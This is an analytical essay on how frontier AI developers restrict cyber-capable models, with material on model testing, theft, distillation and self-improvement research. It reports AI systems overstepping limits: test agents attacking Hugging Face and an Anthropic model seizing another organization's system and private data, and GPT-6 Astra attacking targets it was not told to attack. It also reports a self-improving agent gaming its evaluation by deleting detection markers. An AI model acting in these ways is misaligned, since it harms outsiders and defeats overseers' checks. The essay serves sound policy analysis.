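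Anthropic said it limited access to prevent misuse. Its page about a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains that people could use abilities at this level to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. OpenAI had given a similar reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages, but GPT-2 could only write text.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave access to the model to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security holes before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Partners used the model over the internet, through Anthropic or one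 of three cloud services, and did not receive the weights. This is close to the "central access licensing" that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018.

By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 25 per partner per week over about eight weeks. Somebody has to confirm and repair each flaw, and Anthropic's figure does not show how many have been repaired. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more participants.

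Most potential victims would never have become partners. A small hospital, for example, cannot use Mythos Preview to inspect its systems, but it benefits if Microsoft fixes Windows and the hospital installs the update. It gets much less help with old equipment that nobody updates, or with a program that a local contractor wrote for it.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Mythos Preview could attack computers when told to. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

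These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to complete many steps in a row. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

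With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. But even a modest rate can be enough for an attacker who tries several networks, without knowing the exact rate. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, trying three similar networks gives a 66% chance of taking over at least one.

The attempts would also have been expensive. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens that it read and $125 per million that it wrote, so an attempt that used the whole allowance would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. At three successes in ten attempts, that is roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per network. A skilled human intruder might do 20 hours of work for less. In April, the model would have appealed to criminals mainly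 because it required less skill and many copies could work at once. The newer Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much per token.

AISI cautioned that its simulated company had nobody watching for intruders and lacked some of the defensive software that real companies use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts.

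A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

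### How unusual was it?

Withholding a model gains time only if other developers are some way behind, and Anthropic's lead was apparently small. AISI estimated in February that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace, and it was unclear whether this was a lasting trend or a single jump.

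The dispute escalated in June, when the US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, calling the ability in question a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities at issue were minor and that rival models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

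This is in slight tension with Anthropic's caution in April, though the two positions are compatible because finding a few minor flaws is much easier than taking over a whole network. But if several companies can do most of what the restricted model does, the restriction protects the public only until one of them sells that capability.

Anthropic's later test scores suggest that this time is short. On one of its cybersecurity tests, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Customers were therefore soon using a model that, without its safeguards, was at least as good at this test, and Anthropic had to rely on those safeguards to prevent misuse where it had previously relied on limiting access.

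### Access through a contractor

Unauthorized users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group, communicating through a private online channel, that guessed the model's web address. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group also relied on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training. More than two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had been using the model continuously and still had access.

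The group reportedly did not use the unreleased system for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no sign of an effect on its core systems. This was unauthorized access, but not misuse as defined here, because nobody is known to have caused harm. Anthropic was lucky, since its precautions would presumably not have stopped a criminal with the same contacts from getting in the same way.

Every additional partner makes this kind of accident more likely. Suppose each organization has a 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one intrusion is

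1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

and with 200 organizations it is about 98%. These are invented figures, and they assume that the organizations' chances are independent. They do suggest that a developer with many partners should expect outsiders to get in occasionally and should be able to notice them and cut them off.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet its stronger controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

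OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later anyway, first to a limited set of organizations and then more widely to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI plans to give more people access to those abilities through a program called Daybreak. Anthropic already had much the same arrangement. Its Fable and Mythos models share one underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and only vetted organizations can use Mythos.

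A company that sells a dangerous model this way depends on its safeguards in a way that Anthropic did not in April, because a customer who gets around them can use the restricted abilities.

Reported cases of anyone misusing Astra's restricted abilities are hard to find. One of the more worrying results came from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets it had not been told to attack, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The tests involved no customers and harmed no real systems. Vetting customers would not fix this problem, because an honest security company could give Astra a legitimate job and find that it had attacked somebody else.

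### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated. About 700 of them joined a real attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI described the incident in reports the following month, and METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

This was not misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face. It was partly a mistake by the builders, who failed to isolate the system, and partly an act of the system, which did something its operators had not asked for. The incident shows that a company can harm outsiders with a system it has not released. Hugging Face had not bought the system or agreed to the test, and had no reason to know it was taking place.

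Anthropic had similar failures. According to documents for its planned stock market listing, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic and an outside partner had meant to run the tests without internet access, but somebody set them up incorrectly. One model, an early version, had an impossible task. It kept trying, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, changed settings there and accessed a person's private data.

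The missing barrier was a builder's mistake, but how to classify what the model did next is less clear. The mistake explains nearly everything if the model had no way to tell a practice target from a real one, but if it had good reason to think the system was real, it also acted against its operators' wishes. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. Some sessions lasted long enough that a person checking even once during a working day should have had time to stop them, which points to a further mistake.

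These accidents are relevant to misuse because they show what the systems could do. The early version took control of a stranger's system even though it was not attempting theft. A thief would use the same model against a chosen target. Secrecy would not have protected the organizations affected by the tests, which needed the builders to contain and monitor the models.

### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is the usual reference on how hard model weights are to steal. It defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should withstand.

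| Security level | Who it should stop | Roughly what the attackers have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
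| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind's recommendations for models that automate AI research, described earlier, correspond to the third and fourth levels. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor seems to have had resources closer to the first or second. But the group could only use the model, not take its weights, which a company may protect much better than a web address.

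There appears to be no publicly documented case of a thief taking the weights of a leading closed model. This is somewhat reassuring, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice may have reasons not to announce it. In the nearest well-known case, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can help a company build its own system even without the weights.

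Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Acting before the model existed is sensible if good security takes years to build.

The proven large-scale thefts have been of access to AI models. Security researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found criminals using companies' stolen passwords and keys to run AI models at the companies' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. A service called Jet Night sold what it claimed was unlimited access to the most advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription.

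The harm in these cases is mostly that the victims are billed for the thieves' use, and the models appear to be ones anyone could have paid to use. The trade in stolen keys could become much more serious if a thief obtained the keys of an organization that is allowed to use a Mythos model. Anthropic keeps records of requests to Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for abuse. These records would help it find such a thief, but probably only after the thief had used the model for some work.

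### Distillation

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a rival does it without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic threat report, summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named seven companies and gave larger numbers.

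| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

These four add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train its own Qwen models. The reasoning is valuable because it shows Qwen how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

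Distillation copies a model only in part and does not give the copier its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The copy may also lack the original's safety measures. If a company distilled a model that is good at hacking but refuses to help criminals, and then released the copy's weights, criminals could download a model that has much of the original's skill but does not refuse them.

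Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using Claude to develop its internal training systems and to research model design. This is closer to self-improvement than distillation is, since distillation usually produces a model weaker than the original. A company that uses a model as a researcher may learn how to build something new, even if nobody has published the method. Selling access to an automated AI researcher would therefore give some of the benefit of its improvement loop to anyone who could pay for it.

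In September 2026 three US agencies made similar charges, accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

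Outsiders have found these claims hard to check. When a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Fable, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The American companies are Moonshot's competitors, and artists and publishers are suing some of them for training on other people's work without permission.

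The dates also weaken part of one accusation against Moonshot. OpenAI found more than 15,000 users trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* says this raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the burst of requests that OpenAI described came on 24 and 25 July, so those requests could have helped only a later model or a later update. The campaign began on 1 July, however, so some earlier requests may have come in time to help train Kimi K3.

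IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says that a later report of the two companies copying GPT-6 Astra rests largely on anonymous sources. It also quotes Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data collected from its own models by 90% to 99%. The copiers reportedly then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, Anthropic's safeguards mostly changed which model they copied.

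### Which kind of access the evidence favours

Developers can keep a system internal, give it to vetted users, sell it with safeguards or publish its weights. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some reason to prefer vetted access for a system that is much better at hacking than anything on sale. The evidence is limited because these events were not an experiment and most of what is known about them comes from the companies themselves.

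The best evidence about misuse is Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the local American broadcaster WDEZ, AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations the report described. The people involved used the ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic (2026) found no misuse of Mythos models or their safeguarded Fable versions, apart from one case of distillation.

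The clean record is encouraging but not conclusive. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, and it can report only what it detects. Project Glasswing also included only about 200 organizations. If one customer in a thousand misused the model, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no misuse among 200 customers, even without vetting. A clean record is stronger evidence for Fable, which far more people could use, but Fable had been available for less than three months of the period.

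The evidence on distillation favours limited access more clearly. All seven Chinese campaigns targeted models on general sale, and none targeted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Copying a model requires millions of answers, which are hard to collect through a borrowed login without someone noticing. Safeguards may also help. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found the model's defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

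Keeping Mythos Preview entirely inside Anthropic would have protected it from distillation at least as well as vetted access did, and would have kept out the group that got in through a contractor. But Anthropic's partners would not have found those 10,000 flaws, or not as soon, and other companies' models were catching up in the meantime. A purely internal system can also escape during a test, as the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Anthropic's vetted access had one known intrusion and no known attack. The risk seems reasonable for that much gain in defence, though it would seem much less so if the intruders had been criminals.

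Vetted access also has to be dependable. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily, and it then restored the model to a set of American organizations with the government's approval. An executive at the security company Veracode told Fortune that taking such models offline has drawbacks as well as benefits, because companies use them to find flaws in their own code. A withdrawal can leave defenders without the model partway through their repairs, but it would not stop a thief with a copy of the weights from using it.

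As rivals catch up, selling these abilities to ordinary customers behind safeguards becomes easier to defend. The case for publishing the weights of such a system is weaker. Anthropic could in principle shut out the group that got into Mythos Preview, ban the accounts that distillers used and suspend its tests after they went wrong, but it could have done none of this with a downloaded copy.

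## Who publishes self-improvement research now, and who holds back

Researchers published a good deal of their work on self-improving AI online in 2025 and 2026, some of it with working code, even though a published method, like a downloaded model, can't be taken back. The largest AI companies reveal less about how they improve their own models, and some researchers who used to share their code have started companies that share less.

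### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are close to impossible for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system rewrites its own code, tries the new version on programming problems and uses the results to decide what to rewrite next.

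The system started with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting throughout. The system changed only the program around the model, including its tools and the order of its steps.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a problem that this agent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make that improvement, producing a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the harder of the two tests, the strongest agents go on to 200. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

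Keeping the weaker agents is useful because a change that looks bad at first may make a later improvement possible. The system chooses parents at random, with each agent's chance proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of problems it solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the problems and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine, its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the problems.

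The original agent solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real open-source software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made most of the changes. For example, the system learned to replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best answer.

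Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method missing. The Polyglot scores here come from a small sample of its problems.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

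The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 19 points even when the original agent made every change, so that the program making the changes never improved. It rose by another 11 points when improved agents made the changes. A little over a third of the gain therefore seems to have come from recursive self-improvement, and the rest from ordinary trial and error. Three complete runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, so luck probably does not explain the whole difference.

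The loop could not change its language model or its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Other researchers have since built on the published work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole family lines of agents. A later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

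### Safeguards, and an agent that cheated

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on. They set time limits, restricted network access and recorded every change. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour.

In a separate experiment, one agent did cheat. Claude sometimes wrote out the results of a software test it had never run, and the researchers wanted the system to fix this. They used special markers in the agent's records to detect the fault. After only two changes, that agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and Claude's fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

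The system acted against its operators' wishes, so this was not misuse. But a criminal who ran the same loop would have the same problem, because a system meant to get better at theft may find it easier to falsify its score than to improve.

### What a criminal could take from the paper

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that stronger coding agents could help people create harmful code, but they decided to publish because they believed the benefits of the research outweighed the risks. They promised to release the code, the prompts and the full record of changes, except for any components that give an agent elevated access to a computer. They also advised against using the system for security-sensitive work or outside a sandbox, though anyone intent on misuse could ignore this advice.

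A criminal would get a working method and a set of finished agents. The method can be applied to any problem whose answers a computer can score, harmful or not, and public hacking exercises already have automatic scoring.

The release did not include a language model, and the choice of model can matter more than the loop. On Polyglot, the improved agent solved 30.7% of the problems with OpenAI's o3-mini, while the original agent solved 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no self-improvement. Running the improved agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised this only to 36.8%, so on Polyglot a better model helped more than 80 rounds of the loop did. The loop helped much more on SWE-bench Verified, where the original agent solved 19% of the problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the improved agent solved 59.5% with the same model.

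A criminal who rented Claude or o3-mini would have to run the loop through an account that Anthropic or OpenAI could watch and close. A downloaded model would avoid this but require suitable computers. The $22,000 is more than the $10,000 RAND's researchers imagined for a lone professional thief, though it is not much for a gang.

A criminal with only a weak model might not get far. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey from Stony Brook University, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) report that weaker models produce poorer training signals and benefit far less from self-improvement. They also find that each round typically gains less than the one before, although every round brings the expense again. A criminal who wanted to improve the language model as well would have to pay for training it. Zhang and colleagues left that training for future work because it takes so much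 computing power.

These obstacles are shrinking. Companies have since released models stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for anyone to download, and a method published in 2025 works with whatever model comes out next. But Zhang and colleagues point out that newer models can handle current coding tests with simpler programs around them, so some of their system's discoveries may become less useful.

Publishing the paper probably gave attackers little that they could not already get, which is the first consideration in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of publication. The best agent was only about as good as a leading open-source agent written by people. Publication would have been much harder to defend if the agent had been far better at finding security holes than anything a criminal could download.

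### Clune's reasons and Krueger's criticism

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, one of the paper's two senior authors, has since co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers for more than a decade. He has advised governments on them and co-written a paper in *Science* calling for more attention to AI safety.

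He expects superintelligence to do more good than harm, perhaps by curing all diseases and making basic resources abundant. He also believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so he would rather work on making it safe than leave the work to others. Finally, he thinks the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built systems that automatically search other models for dangerous failures so developers can fix them.

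The inevitability argument is the weakest of these, because anyone can use it to justify almost any research. Shevlane and Dafoe made much the same objection to people who publish because somebody else soon will. Clune's claim about safety is better, since he can point to methods that exist. But a program that finds a model's weaknesses can also help someone exploit them.

None of his reasons settles whether he should publish, and his essay does not discuss what criminals might do with a partly developed system. Yet he expects a long wait for the finished one. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that Clune puts the probability of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. If he is right, useful but unfinished systems could well be around for several years.

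In 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, planned to host a first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement, and the organizers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila, considers such research reckless. He told the magazine Foom that it was "unconscionable" and that researchers were treating the subject like "some random, arcane math problem".

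Foom also asked the organizers why their proposal and website hardly mentioned safety. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis clearer. He said they saw the field as being at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods, and that safety research would be very welcome.

Zhuge's answer is less reassuring because early systems can do harm. Krueger's description is somewhat unfair to the Darwin Gödel Machine, since Zhang and colleagues discussed safety at some length and took precautions. It better fits their treatment of misuse, which they covered only in a short part of an ethics statement. They weighed the benefits against the risks without estimating either.

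### What the 2026 survey says about misuse

Yang and colleagues devote a section to misuse. They use the word more broadly than it is used here, to include accidents such as an agent deleting a user's files during an ordinary task. They cite a study in which even the safest agent caused such failures in about a quarter of high-stakes test cases.

On deliberate misuse, they note that agents in security exercises can already find and exploit flaws without human help. They also cite evidence that an agent can lose some of its safety training as it improves itself. A criminal who stole a system that refuses harmful requests might therefore find that it refuses fewer after a few rounds of improvement.

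Self-improvement may also endanger the system's owner. An attacker who slips malicious material into a self-improving system's data, memory or tools may affect every later version. Yampolskiy's 2015 list included hackers who alter unfinished code, and self-improvement could spread such an alteration without further work by the hacker. Researchers are studying this openly too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, cites a paper on coding agents that poison themselves as they evolve.

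Yang and colleagues are not very optimistic about the available defences. A person can approve each risky action, but people who approve many actions quickly tend to stop checking them. Developers can train a model to refuse, but attackers can get around this by wording requests carefully or editing the model. A sandbox contains accidental damage, but strong isolation is expensive to provide for every action, and it would not stop a criminal who owns the sandbox. Their section on misuse does not propose keeping methods secret, and the survey comes with a public collection of material on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

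### People and AI improving AI together

In December 2025, two researchers at Meta argued that AI developers should build systems to do research with people instead of replacing them (Weston and Foerster, 2025, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*). They call this co-improvement. They want new tests of how well an AI helps a person choose problems, design experiments and interpret results, and want developers to train models to do well on them.

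They expect co-improvement to be faster than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer the research at each step. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so people would still face that problem eventually.

Co-improvement does more to keep people in control of the system than to prevent misuse. A system that collaborates well is also more useful to a criminal who works with it. Co-improvement might reduce misuse inside a company, because it keeps more people involved who could object.

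Weston and Foerster favour openness because it lets other researchers verify results and build on them. They accept that developers may have to manage openness to prevent harm. But they have noticed companies moving away from open research. They quote an earlier warning that "concerns about misuse should not be used as an excuse" when the real motive is competition.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

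The best-documented recent change in a company's publishing rules had a commercial motive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

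The newspaper's account came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers now. The transformer is the design behind most of today's language models, and other companies, including OpenAI, built their products on it.

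Some of the restrictions would be hard to justify as protection against misuse. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. A low test score is of little use to a criminal. DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, where a safety reason is easier to imagine because a criminal might exploit them. But DeepMind could warn OpenAI privately and publish later.

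An embargo that a company adopts to delay competitors can also delay criminals. If a withheld paper describes a better way for AI to improve itself, defenders gain six months, but they can't make much use of that time if nobody tells them what is coming.

The new rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. The data company Zeki found that in the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publishing rules. However, current and former employees told Nolan about other causes, including low morale and the money available elsewhere. A quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which generally does not publish this kind of research either, so a wish to publish is unlikely to be the main reason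 people left.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. A rival can learn something about DeepMind's unpublished methods by hiring the people who developed them, as far as their contracts allow. A criminal gang can't do that so easily, so commercial secrecy may work better against criminals than against the competitors it was meant for.

### Anthropic's stated practice

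Before it had much of a business to protect, Anthropic gave a safety reason for withholding research. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more efficient or better at tasks of any sort. Anthropic does publish alignment research, including some that is also commercially useful.

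Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its first Claude model, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed.

Anthropic withheld research because it was worried about the speed of progress, not misuse. A very similar worry led MIRI to make its research private in 2018, but MIRI was not trying to sell an AI. Anthropic can still use the training methods it withholds, so its policy slows everyone except itself. This was a minor problem in 2023, when Anthropic could present itself as following the leaders, but it is a larger one now that METR has found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as before.

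The safety reason may still be true, since publishing the method would presumably speed up the rest of the field as well. But Anthropic now sacrifices little by following the policy, which also protects its lead, so outsiders can't treat it as strong evidence of caution. Delaying Claude in 2022 was better evidence, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be early to market.

### New companies

Recursive Superintelligence worked in secret before announcing itself in 2026. The company says recursively self-improving AI is the fastest path to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then apply the approach to other sciences.

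Schlak found the founders guarded about their exact method. This is a noticeable change for Clune, whose university group released its code the year before. In his essay, Clune promises to put safety first but does not mention secrecy. The reason may be commercial, since investors who put in $650 million will not want a rival to get the method free. The founders may also have safety in mind, but they do not appear to have given that as the reason.

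The company's budget also affects how useful a leak would be, and to whom. In July 2026 it agreed to a $410 million deal for computing services, announced in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026). That would pay for more than 18,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine at the 2025 price. If the company's method needs computing on this scale, a stolen description would be of little use to an ordinary gang but could be very useful to another large company or a government.

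Other well-known researchers have left to start companies. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence with $1.1 billion from its first investors. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's former chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. It is too early to judge how much either company will publish.

### Has anyone named misuse as the reason?

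Since 2023, no researcher or group appears to have announced that it was withholding a self-improvement method because criminals might abuse a partly developed system. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close by leaving out the components that give an agent elevated access, but they published the method itself. McCandlish of Anthropic worried about giving others a roadmap, but his concern was that it would help them go faster.

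Companies have given misuse as a reason for restricting models, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Restricting models is sensible because someone with access to a finished model can start attacking computers the same day, whereas someone with a training method still needs a great deal of money and computing power. Companies also have enough commercial reasons to keep their methods private that they seldom need to decide whether misuse alone would justify doing so.

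The decision to stop publishing is more likely to fall to a university researcher who finds a cheap method that works on a downloadable model. If spending $22,000 on a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine could produce an agent far better at hacking than any on sale, restricting access to the leading companies' models would do little to stop a criminal who had read the paper. Publishing would help the researcher's career, and they would have no product to protect by keeping the method secret.
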